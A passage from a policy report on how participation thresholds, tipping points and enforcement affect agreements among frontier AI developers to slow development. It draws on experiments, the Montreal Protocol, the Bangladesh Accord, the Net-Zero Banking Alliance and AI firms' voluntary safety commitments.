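People in experiments often dislike agreements that leave free riders outside, even agreements they would profit from. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested this in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. Players in groups of four could join an organisation that would punish any member who didn't contribute. Once the members knew who had joined, the organisation was set up only if they all agreed.

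In one version, every unit that a player contributed returned 0.4 units to each of the four players. If three members each contributed a unit, each got back 1.2, a profit of 0.2, while the outsider also got 1.2 and kept its own unit. Standard theory predicts that three members would accept this. In another version the return was 0.65, so even two members could profit. Groups often set up organisations, and contributions rose when they did, but most organisations included all four players. Members frequently voted down smaller ones, giving up a profit rather than letting someone else free-ride.

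In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund had groups vote on the minimum number of members before anyone decided whether to join. Players who care only about their own earnings should choose the most efficient minimum and then meet it. But some groups chose a larger minimum than was efficient, or blocked an efficient agreement that would have let some players stay out. The researchers attribute both results to a dislike of unequal outcomes.

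The cost of enforcement also matters. In an earlier experiment, *The problem of maintaining compliance within stable coalitions* (2011), McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues made members pay for an enforcer. In theory, this should have led to larger agreements, because more members are needed to cover the extra cost. In practice, groups provided less of the public good than when compliance was automatic and free. If checking compliance cost each of the six developers 3, each member of a four-member agreement would lose 1, so the lowest workable threshold would rise to five.

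Company boards might be more willing than these players to accept a profitable agreement that let a rival stay out. But a chief executive would find it hard to explain to investors why a competitor was getting 12 while their own company got 2. The experiments suggest that drafters should expect some resistance to any rule that exempts one or two known rivals.

### Six developers of different sizes

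Counting signatures ignores differences in size between developers, which the example of six equal developers leaves out. Suppose instead that the six control 30%, 25%, 20%, 12%, 8% and 5% of the computing power used for frontier AI (compute for short). A developer has a veto if the others together can't meet the threshold.

| Threshold | Lowest coverage at which it can take effect | Who can block it alone |
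|---|---|---|
| Any four developers | 45% | Nobody |
| Any five developers | 70% | Nobody |
| Two-thirds of compute | 67% | Nobody |
| Four developers with two-thirds of compute | 67% | Nobody |
| 80% of compute | 80% | The two largest |
| The three largest, by name | 75% | Each of those three |
| All six | 100% | Everyone |

A threshold of any four developers could be met by the four smallest, which together control only 45% of compute. Suppose each member still loses 10 by following the rules, and the benefit to everyone is proportional to the members' share of compute, reaching the same 18 as before if all six developers follow the rules. At 45%, the benefit is 8.1, so each member ends up 1.9 worse off. A threshold of four worked for equal developers because any four of them had two-thirds of the compute.

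A two-thirds threshold restores that protection, because no developer can block the agreement alone. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used the same fraction, along with a minimum of 11 states. But if the largest developer refuses, the other five have 70% between them and all of them must sign. Even the developer with 5% then has a veto, much as Russia did after the US abandoned Kyoto. Three developers, with 30%, 25% and 12%, could also reach two-thirds by themselves. Requiring at least four developers would prevent a pact among three companies from looking like an industry agreement, but if the largest refused, each of the others would still have a veto.

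With a threshold of 80%, the two largest developers each have a veto. The third has exactly 20%, so the others can just reach the threshold without it. If its share rose to 21%, it would have a veto too. Small measurement errors could therefore decide who has a veto, and developers would have good reason to argue about them.

Unequal sizes also make it harder to share the gains. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies this kind of theory to orbital debris, includes a test for the group as a whole, which is that the members' total gain must exceed the sum of what each could get by leaving on its own. If it does, the members that gain most can pay the others enough to stay; otherwise, no division of the gains will keep everyone in.

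For these six, two-thirds of compute with a minimum of four developers seems the most sensible starting point. It avoids an immediate veto and keeps members from slowing down while most of the frontier moves ahead. But it depends heavily on the largest developer, so the others would do well to find out whether that company will sign before they set the threshold.

### What to count, and for how long

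Most proposals for AI treaties would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of computing operations, as a stand-in for what this report calls a capability threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed limits from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a 10,000-fold range. A participation threshold based on compute would instead need each developer's share of total compute, which means estimating the compute of companies that haven't signed and have no duty to report it.

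Compute is relatively easy to measure, because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. Still, the drafters would have to settle several questions:

- Whose compute is it? Many developers rent chips from cloud companies. If the owner counted, Amazon or Microsoft might hold the decisive share, as Panama does in shipping.
- Which uses count? Scholefield and Barten's review notes a dispute over whether to include computing after the main training run. Leaving it out would miss the AI agents that now do a growing share of research.
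- What is the unit? Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. They count training operations in a standard number format or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher figure, so that a developer can't shrink its total by changing formats.

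Capability is closer to the agreement's purpose but much harder to certify. Scholefield and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as an immature science, in which a small change to a prompt can alter the result. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Revenue is easier to audit, at least for listed companies. But a revenue threshold would give no weight to a research company with no products, however advanced its models, and far too little to Chinese developers for their technical importance, because they charge a fraction of American prices.

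Whichever measure they choose, the drafters must decide whether to fix its values in advance or let them change. Kyoto used emissions from 1990, and Paris used the latest figures countries had reported by the time they adopted the agreement, so everyone could work out in advance whose ratification would matter. The shipping conventions used the current fleet, which kept changing, so in 2015 nobody was sure whether the ballast water threshold had been met.

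Old figures did little harm in climate treaties because national emissions change slowly, but AI compute changes quickly. Suppose the three largest of the six developers have signed, with 75% of the compute between them, and a new company enters with a quarter as much compute as all six had before. The signatories' share falls to 60%, below the two-thirds threshold, even though none of them has withdrawn. A frozen table would leave out the newcomer and let the agreement take effect. Current figures would prevent that, and if the agreement were already in effect, they could trigger a suspension clause.

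Even if compute is counted accurately, a problem arises as training needs less of it. If a developer needs 5% of today's frontier compute to train a model as capable as today's best, and this requirement falls by two-thirds each year, about 0.6% will be enough after two years. An agreement that covered 95% of compute would then leave outsiders with enough for nine such models. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, anticipates this problem and has members meet at least once a year to review the limits on training. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising such limits as often as every couple of months.

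A reasonable compromise would be to publish a table of shares when the agreement opens, have an outside auditor update it every six months, and keep it fixed between updates. The auditor could see the companies' confidential figures and publish only rounded shares. Developers would know how much each signature counted for the next six months, and a sudden change in one company's chip orders couldn't start or stop the agreement overnight. A company close to a cut-off would still have an incentive to time its purchases around the update.

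### What the draft AI treaties provide

The people who draft AI treaties have paid much more attention to limits on models than to who must join before those limits apply. Scholefield and colleagues call their proposal a "conditional" treaty, but the condition concerns risk rather than whether other countries join. Auditors could pause a model's development if they judged the danger unacceptable.

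Miotti's draft has a participation threshold of two states. It would take effect 60 days after any two ratified it, and would ban them from developing models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Two states with no frontier developers could bring it into force while giving up almost nothing and slowing no one down. If the United States and one small ally ratified, American companies would have to stop developing models above the limit while Chinese companies could continue, and the US would need six months to withdraw. A threshold that low gives a major AI power hardly any protection against being bound when its rivals are not, so a cautious government would wait for them to ratify first.

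Even a threshold of two does not guarantee that a treaty will take effect quickly. A 2007 convention on recognising registered partnerships across borders needs only two ratifications. Spain has ratified it, Portugal has signed it, and after 19 years it is still not in force.

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on particular countries, with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council. Its closing articles cover amendment, withdrawal and duration, but they set no number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. Yet a country that left would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Because leaving would be so difficult, a government would want to know exactly who else was bound before it joined.

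## Whether early members draw in the rest: tipping points

In the original six-developer example, an agreement among four never grows, because a fifth developer would lose 7 by joining. Supporters of starting small hope that each new member will make joining more attractive to the next, until membership passes a tipping point and the remaining outsiders join out of self-interest.

### One missing developer

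The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling's 1971 work on segregation. In his model, people leave a neighbourhood once enough others of their own race have left, so a few departures can set off many more. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) extended this to any yes-or-no choice whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others make it, such as going on strike or walking out of a boring lecture. Each person acts once a certain number of others have acted. Granovetter called that number the person's threshold, but this section calls it a "requirement" to avoid confusion with the participation threshold.

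Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, one will riot after one other person has, one after two others have, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. But if someone who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needs one, the first person breaks the window and nobody follows. A newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

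The same thing can happen with six developers. If they will join an agreement once 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others have joined, respectively, all six join, one after another. If the second developer requires two others instead of one, only the first joins.

Even then, an agreement of all six would be stable if they could reach it, because each would have at least as many fellow members as it requires. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains that Schelling looked for every stable outcome, whereas Granovetter looked for the one a group reaches when it starts from nobody. A participation threshold can get developers from the bad outcome to the good one. With a threshold of three, the developer that requires nobody and the two that each require two others can all sign safely. The third signature binds all three, and the other three developers then follow. Drafters would have to guess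 where the gap in requirements is, since developers have good reasons not to reveal them.

Real developers are less mechanical than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes such cascades less sensitive to small differences between groups. In the stalled group of six, if any outsider joined for its own reasons, perhaps after a frightening incident, all the rest would follow. But with only five outsiders, it would be unwise to count on this happening.

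Granovetter also warned against inferring what people want from what a group does. No head of a frontier developer has promised to pause if all the others do, but this doesn't show that none of them wants to. The same silence would result if most were willing to follow and nobody was willing to go second. Quick agreement can mislead too. Four AI leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September, which looks like a cascade, but each may have joined because agreeing required nothing of them.

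### A benefit that grows with membership

The six-developer example can have a tipping point if membership becomes more valuable as the agreement grows. Suppose each member receives a benefit of 2 for every other member, perhaps from sharing the cost of audits or exchanging research. If *k* developers are already in, an outsider that joins gains 2*k* and loses the usual 7, so its net gain is 2*k* − 7.

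| Members already in | Outsider stays out | Outsider joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 3 |

The gain from joining turns positive at four members. Without a participation threshold, no developer would want to join first, so the agreement would have no members. Once four have joined, the fifth and sixth want to join too, and everyone ends up with 18.

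An agreement of five is stable without a suspension clause, because leaving lowers a member's payoff from 13 to 12. With only four members, leaving raises a member's payoff from 8 to 9 if the other three carry on. As in the original example, a suspension clause removes this incentive, because the leaver's payoff then falls from 8 to 0. The agreement needs the clause only until a fifth developer joins, but without it the fourth member might leave before then.

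Drafters should therefore set the participation threshold no lower than the tipping point. With a threshold of four, signing leaves a developer no worse off than refusing, whatever the others do. With a threshold of three, the agreement can take effect with three members and gain no more, because a fourth would lose 1 by joining. The three members would get 3 each and the three outsiders 9 each, for a total of 36, compared with 108 if all six joined.

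Departures can also prompt more departures. If two of the six members leave together, each of the remaining four would again gain by leaving, much as a climate alliance of banks fell apart after its large American members left. The clause that keeps four members together would give some protection against this too, but it would suspend the agreement at once if a third member left anyway.

### When a few can tip the rest

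Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, set out when a small group of countries can bring everyone else into a treaty. They call such a group a tipping set, and it exists if three conditions hold:

1. The cost of joining falls as more countries join.
2. Staying out has a cost, which stays constant or rises as more countries join.
3. Once enough countries have joined, staying out costs the others more than joining would.

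The paper assumes that everybody gets the same benefit from a safer climate, whether they join or not, so that benefit doesn't affect the decision. It gives two reasons why the cost of joining falls. Members can share the cost of developing new technology, and a country loses less business if its competitors bear the same costs.

Unleaded petrol is a good example of a tipping point. The United States moved first and paid to work out how to replace lead and modify engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to build the new engines anyway to keep selling to Americans. Other countries then had to pay for little more than changes to their refineries. Italian petrol stations sold unleaded fuel years before Italy formally adopted it, because German tourists needed it for their cars.

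A single party can sometimes lead all the others to join, but it may be the one with the most to lose by joining. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's numerical examples, each of ten agents earns 1 for every other member if it joins. Agent 1 earns 0.91 by staying out, agent 2 earns 1.82, and so on up to agent 10, which earns 9.1. If agent 10 joins, agent 1 prefers to join as well, then agent 2, and so on through agent 9. But agent 10 then earns only 9, slightly less than the 9.1 it would get by staying out. Heal and Kunreuther treat the outcome in which everyone joins as stable, but by their own figures agent 10 would do better to leave unless somebody kept paying it to stay.

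Competition between AI developers might not satisfy the first condition the way Heal and Kunreuther expect. When a rival slows down, a developer that also slows loses fewer customers to it, but a developer that keeps racing can win more customers from it. Tipping requires the first effect to be larger. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, the two effects cancel out, since racing is worth exactly 1 more than slowing whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, the first effect is larger. Whether AI developers have a tipping point without any member benefit therefore depends largely on which game they are playing.

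### Treaties designed to tip

The economist Scott Barrett thinks negotiators should create tipping points instead of hoping to find them. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), he argues that states find it hard to make each other cooperate but fairly easy to coordinate, which means doing what they already want to do as long as others do it too.

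A rule for oil tankers shows how early members can draw in the rest. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater as ballast and then flush the oily water into the ocean. Governments spent more than fifty years trying to limit these discharges. Limits were the cheapest solution in principle, but they were almost impossible to monitor. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) recounts how governments switched in the 1970s to requiring separate tanks for oil and ballast water. Separate tanks cost more and left less room for cargo, but any port could see whether a ship had them and turn it away if it didn't. Once enough ports did so, owners wanted tankers that every port would accept. Nearly all tankers now comply.

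Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people would choose such a second-best rule. Groups of five students voted four times on which of two games to play, and after each vote they played the chosen game for five rounds. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, each student earned 10 a round if everyone contributed. In the other, contributing was the better choice once at least three others did, but the most that all five could each earn was 8 a round.

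All 20 groups began with the prisoner's dilemma. Contributions fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last among the groups still playing it. Half the groups never tried the tipping game, but all the others learned to contribute fully in it. When the tipping game could also pay 10, all 20 groups had switched to it by the second vote. In another version, students had to play both games before voting. Five of those 20 groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game and never chose it afterwards.

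Negotiators may make the same mistake as the students. A direct limit on the pace of AI research resembles the limit on oil discharges, in that it aims at the right thing but outsiders can hardly check compliance. A resident outside evaluator is more like a separate ballast tank, because customers and cloud companies can see whether a developer has one. If enough of them refused to deal with developers without one, those developers would probably let evaluators in. But this would slow AI development only if evaluators had the power to stop some of a developer's work, and developers would be less willing to admit evaluators with that power.

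### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a treaty whose early members drew in the rest. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the original text and lists who had joined. On 16 September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the protocol.

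The protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 if it had been ratified by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. By that date it had 30 parties. Almost half of them had ratified since 16 December, so the fixed date seems to have sped up ratification. Ten months later the protocol had 50 parties.

The Montreal Protocol's first duties were modest. Rich countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from the middle of 1989, then cut it by 20% from the middle of 1993 and by half from the middle of 1998. Poorer countries that used very little could wait ten more years. A country that joined late immediately had to meet the duties that already applied to the founders, so it could not get easier initial terms by waiting.

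Members could also tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, if that majority accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The result bound all members, so a few reluctant ones could not keep the rules weak. Members used these powers and a series of amendments to turn the cuts into a ban. Rich countries had phased out CFCs by 1995 and the whole world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

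Outsiders faced growing restrictions on trade:

- Within a year of the start, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members.
- From 1993, poorer members could not export the chemicals to non-members, and other members had to count such exports as their own consumption.
- Members were to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those as well.
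- Members were also to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Experts found this impractical, and it never happened.

The import bans resemble the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, except that a non-member could escape them by obeying the limits and reporting its data.

In 1990 the members added a fund through which rich countries would cover poorer countries' costs of giving up the chemicals. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). By August 2010 the protocol had 196 parties, nearly every country.

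The trade restrictions created a tipping point because each broken trading link hurts both sides. As membership grows, an outsider loses more trade by staying out and would lose less by joining, since fewer outsiders remain. Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides (2021) on Barrett's 2016 article give the formula, which also works for six developers. Suppose members refuse to deal with outsiders, perhaps by not sharing data or buying services, and each side loses 3 for each broken link. An outsider's gain from joining is then 6*k* − 22, where *k* is again the number already in. An outsider therefore gains by joining once at least four developers are in, but the first member would lose 22 instead of 7.

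With four members and two outsiders, each member would be 4 worse off than with no agreement, but with five members, each would be 2 better off. A boycott would therefore require a threshold of five instead of four, unless the first four were sure that the others would follow. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a public good produces a coordination game at best, so staying out together can still be stable.

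### Trade threats or cheap substitutes

Barrett credits the trade measures with much of the protocol's success. In his account, members never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because the restrictions would also have protected members, by preventing CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

Heal and Kunreuther give more credit to DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs. They argue that DuPont's work on substitutes made a ban profitable for the company, that its change of mind led the United States to sign, and that other countries followed. The timing only partly fits this account, because DuPont supported international limits in 1986 but did not announce until March 1988, six months after the signing, that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The treaty probably also sped up work on substitutes, because a company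 is more willing to invest in a new product when governments have promised to restrict the old one.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several other advantages in the ozone case. The danger was easy to explain, since a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer. Scientists agreed on the cause, and for most countries the benefits of acting exceeded the costs. For some influential states, this was true even if nobody else acted. Those states were not in a prisoner's dilemma, so they had reason to act without a threshold or a threat. Barrett largely agrees and calls the conditions for protecting the ozone layer unusually favourable.

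The dates partly separate the causes. The first 50 parties joined before the fund existed and before the deadline for the first import ban, so neither money nor an actual loss of trade can have persuaded them, though the threat of losing trade might have. That threat would have worked especially well on poorer countries that imported their CFCs, because joining let them keep using CFCs for ten years, while staying out would eventually cut off their supply. For the 146 that joined later, the fund, the trade measures and ever cheaper substitutes all encouraged joining, and nobody can say how many would have joined without one of them.

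Most likely, self-interest and the prospect of substitutes got the large producers to start, and the trade measures and the fund brought in most of the rest. A mild trade threat was enough because joining was cheap. If substitutes had cost ten times as much, members would have needed a much harsher threat, and might not have been willing to carry it out.

### A quarter of the group

People who want a small group to change an industry sometimes cite a tipping point of 25%. It comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, random pairs within each group saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

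The researchers then added people who were told always to use a different name. When these people made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. When they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others, and sometimes all of them, adopted it. In one pair of trials, one extra person made the difference between failure and success.

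Centola and colleagues say the 25% figure is not universal. In their model it depends partly on how many past meetings people remember, and they expect it to be somewhat higher where people are attached to the old convention.

A larger difference is that the players lost nothing by giving up the old name once others had done the same, because they only wanted to match and didn't care what the face was called. A developer that slows down gives up something of value even if every other developer has slowed too. If the rest of an industry paused, a company that only wanted to match would pause too, but one that wanted to win the market might speed up. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that in collective action problems, those who change early are often worse off for it, even when everybody has reasons to change.

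The committed minority also kept using a losing name for as long as the researchers wanted, and no company's board would accept losses on those terms. A percentage from groups of 20 to 30 is also weak evidence about six developers, a quarter of which is one and a half. The finding is more relevant to the parts of an agreement where developers only need to do the same thing, such as use a common format for incident reports. Two large developers that insisted on one format could probably get the rest to use it.

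### What AI developers copy, and what they exploit

AI developers meet some of the conditions for tipping. Joining could become more attractive as membership grew, because members could share the cost of auditors and tests, and each would worry about fewer rivals racing ahead. But developers currently lose almost nothing by staying out, and the market may reward them for it.

AI developers also have nothing like DuPont's substitutes. A chemical company that stopped selling CFCs could sell another coolant to the same customers, but a developer that holds back a more capable model has only a less capable one to sell. Better safety methods might eventually provide a substitute, if they let developers build equally capable models at lower risk. Research into those methods would then do more for an agreement than another round of talks, but it would take a large breakthrough to make restraint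 as cheap as switching coolants.

One developer's example can lead others to follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI has promised to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators. But neither measure requires a company to release or train its models later than its rivals do.

When developers have held models back, rivals have taken advantage. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic chose not to release an early version of its chatbot Claude, partly because it feared starting a race. Google had also withheld its chatbot, LaMDA, from most of the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly gained a lead with the public. Google and Anthropic then had to catch up, and both had launched their own chatbots by the end of March 2023. The clearest cascade among AI developers so far was therefore towards faster release, and it took about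 four months.

This was not a fair test of an agreement, because neither company had publicly offered to keep waiting if OpenAI did, and Anthropic was then a small start-up whose chatbot might have attracted little attention. But it fits the worry that a rival's restraint makes racing more profitable. It also shows how one company's decision, in this case OpenAI's in 2022, can change what everyone else has to do, which is what Heal and Kunreuther look for in a tipping set. Today a group that could tip the others towards restraint would probably need to include both OpenAI and Anthropic, because each can point to the other as its reason for not slowing down.

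On this evidence, developers copy one another's safety measures when these require little sacrifice, and compete harder when a rival slows down. A founding group would therefore have to provide a benefit that grows as more developers join, or persuade governments and large customers to provide it. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for capabilities research may soon provide better evidence, because it slows Anthropic a little and any rival could adopt it within a week.

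## Whether companies join and keep their word

After an agreement meets its threshold, its members still have to do what they promised. AI developers have made several joint promises since 2023, none with a participation threshold. A factory safety agreement in the clothing trade is a closer precedent. It needed four signatures to take effect and had only two when a building full of factories collapsed.

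### Two signatures out of four

In 2010, fires at two clothing factories in Bangladesh killed 50 workers. Unions and campaign groups then drafted an agreement under which the foreign brands that bought the clothes would pay for independent safety inspections. PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed in March 2012 and promised up to $1 million. The programme would start once at least three other well-known brands or retailers had signed, according to SGB Online's *PVH Corp. to Spend $1MM to Improve Factory Safety in Bangladesh*.

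*The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013), by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two campaign groups that took part, recounts what happened next. The German retailer Tchibo signed in September 2012. Gap had helped write the text but decided in October to run its own programme instead. In November a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 112 workers, but no other brand signed. Walmart, Tesco and two other retailers proposed a vaguer plan in December. The agreement was still two signatures short on 24 April 2013, when the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

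There was some reason for a threshold, because many factories supply several brands and an owner is more likely to pay for repairs if several customers insist on them. But PVH and Tchibo would have risked little by starting on their own, since a brand doesn't lose its market to competitors by inspecting its suppliers. With a threshold of two, inspections could have begun seven months before the Rana Plaza collapse. They would have covered only the two companies' own suppliers, so they might not have saved anyone there, but they would probably have made some other factories safer. AI developers have a better case for a threshold, because a developer that slows down first may lose its lead.

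Brands joined within weeks of the collapse. On 5 May the unions published a new text, closely based on the old one, and gave brands ten days to endorse it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, agreed on 13 May. Almost 40 companies followed within days, and 67 had signed by 4 July. Two years later there were 220 signatories, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

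A disaster was not enough by itself, since no companies had joined after the Tazreen fire. Rana Plaza killed about ten times as many people, but this time the unions also set a deadline and the biggest buyer moved early. It is impossible to say how much each of these mattered. The failed agreement of 2012 helped because it left the unions with most of a text ready, which they could publish 11 days after the collapse.

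The 2013 Accord placed legal duties on the brands. An independent inspector could order repairs and publish the findings. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to maintain orders from their main suppliers for two years if this was commercially viable. A committee with a neutral chair and equal numbers of company and union representatives heard disputes. Disputes it couldn't settle could go to binding arbitration, and courts in most countries would enforce the result.

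By the end of the Accord's first term, in May 2018, inspectors had visited more than 1,600 factories. The factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many missed their deadlines. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs and failing to help pay for them. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million. Two cases is few for a pact with some 200 corporate members, perhaps because most brands complied or because the unions could afford only a few cases.

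The Accord was cheap for the brands. It capped each company's contribution to the running costs at $500,000 a year, and the factories paid for many of the repairs. Gap and Walmart refused to join anyway. They and other North American companies set up a rival programme that gave unions no right to take the companies to arbitration. AI developers that disliked a strict agreement could also set up their own pact and point to it when critics asked why they had not joined the strict one.

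The legal duties have outlasted the first five-year term. Just Style counted at least 192 companies that signed an extension in 2018. When the extension was about to expire in 2021, brands and factory owners wanted a replacement that was not legally binding, according to Inside Retail Asia's *A new accord to protect garment workers is in effect* (2021). The unions refused to endorse one, and the brands remained legally liable. The Rana Plaza collapse had happened eight years earlier, so the shock alone cannot explain why the brands conceded. More likely, they did not want to be seen leaving a safety agreement over the objections of the workers' unions.

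### Promises that were free to break

The Free State Project met a much larger threshold. Jason Sorens, then a political science graduate student, proposed in 2001 that 20,000 libertarians move to one small state to influence its politics. Signers later chose New Hampshire. Nobody had to move until 20,000 people had signed, and each signer then had five years to move. The 20,000th person signed in February 2016.

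Ten years later, the project's leaders put the number of movers at about 6,000, according to NHPR's *'The center of NH political thought'* (2026). Even if all of them had signed the pledge, they would make up only 30% of the signers, and nearly 2,000 people had already moved before the project met its threshold. Signing took a few minutes, and breaking the pledge had no penalty. Some people had signed more than a decade before the pledge took effect, and by then a job or family might have kept them where they were. A pledge that stays open for years therefore needs an expiry date for signatures, or a way to ask early signers whether they still mean it.

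The project has nonetheless been a political success. One of the people who moved is now the majority leader of the state's House of Representatives. A few thousand committed people can achieve a lot in a small state even if the others never come, but an agreement to slow AI development needs most of its members to comply. If only two of the six developers in the example kept their word, those two would lose 4 each and the other four would gain 6 each.

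The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had no threshold, and its members were free to leave. Forty-three banks founded it in April 2021 with United Nations backing, and membership later passed 140. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set targets for 2030. The promise may not have changed much. In a 2024 study of lending in Europe, Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with such commitments had not cut credit to high-emission sectors more than other banks had.

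Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024. By 7 January the other five of the six largest American banks had left, under pressure from Republican politicians that included threats of antitrust action. Canada's big banks left the same month, followed by several Japanese banks. The remaining members loosened the alliance's rules in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

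American politics explains the first departures better than the later ones. Barclays said the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work, because most of the global banks had left. Each departure gave the remaining banks less reason to stay. Weaker rules didn't help, because by then the problem was the missing members. A one-year notice period would at least have prevented six of the most important members from leaving within five weeks, and might have given the others time to respond.

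### What AI companies delivered

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

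These scores measure what companies have published, which may differ from what they have done. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Other scores are too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. All 16 companies passed the question on joining a forum for sharing information because they all belonged to the same government consortium. A company that kept a promise might also have done the same thing without making one. For example, every company reported what its models can do, which also helps it sell them.

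The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later companies barely develop frontier models. As an agreement grows, its rules may fit the later signatories least, and counting those companies towards a threshold would then make the agreement look stronger than it is.

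At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, and later 20, made stronger promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level. On paper, this promise applied whatever rivals did, although each company could choose its own limits.

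The frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that only four companies had published one by September 2024, three of them by the time of the Seoul summit. The number had risen to 12 by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The other eight of the 20 signatories included all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

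If the six developers kept a pacing agreement at the same 60% rate (12 out of 20), three or four would comply. If three complied, each of them would lose 1, and if four did, each would gain 2. But 60% is probably too high for an agreement that nobody enforces, because slowing down is far harder than publishing a document.

The 12 frameworks also commit the companies to less than the Seoul text suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their rules, but the companies could have done much better by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every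 criterion would have scored 54%.

The frameworks' wording matters more than their scores. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Several measure risk against what competitors are doing, which would let all the companies relax their safeguards together. Some companies weakened later versions without explaining why. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained its reasons, but the change is hard to reconcile with the commitments it had signed in Seoul. Nobody could enforce those commitments, because they have no judge and no penalty.

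California has since given such frameworks some legal force through a law called SB 53. Stelling and colleagues explain that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it isn't clear what would count as a violation. A million dollars is very little to a frontier developer. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague commitment, such as a promise to consider something, is hard to violate.

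### A code with a law behind it

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to go with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies to every company that offers such models in the EU. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have to show it some other way.

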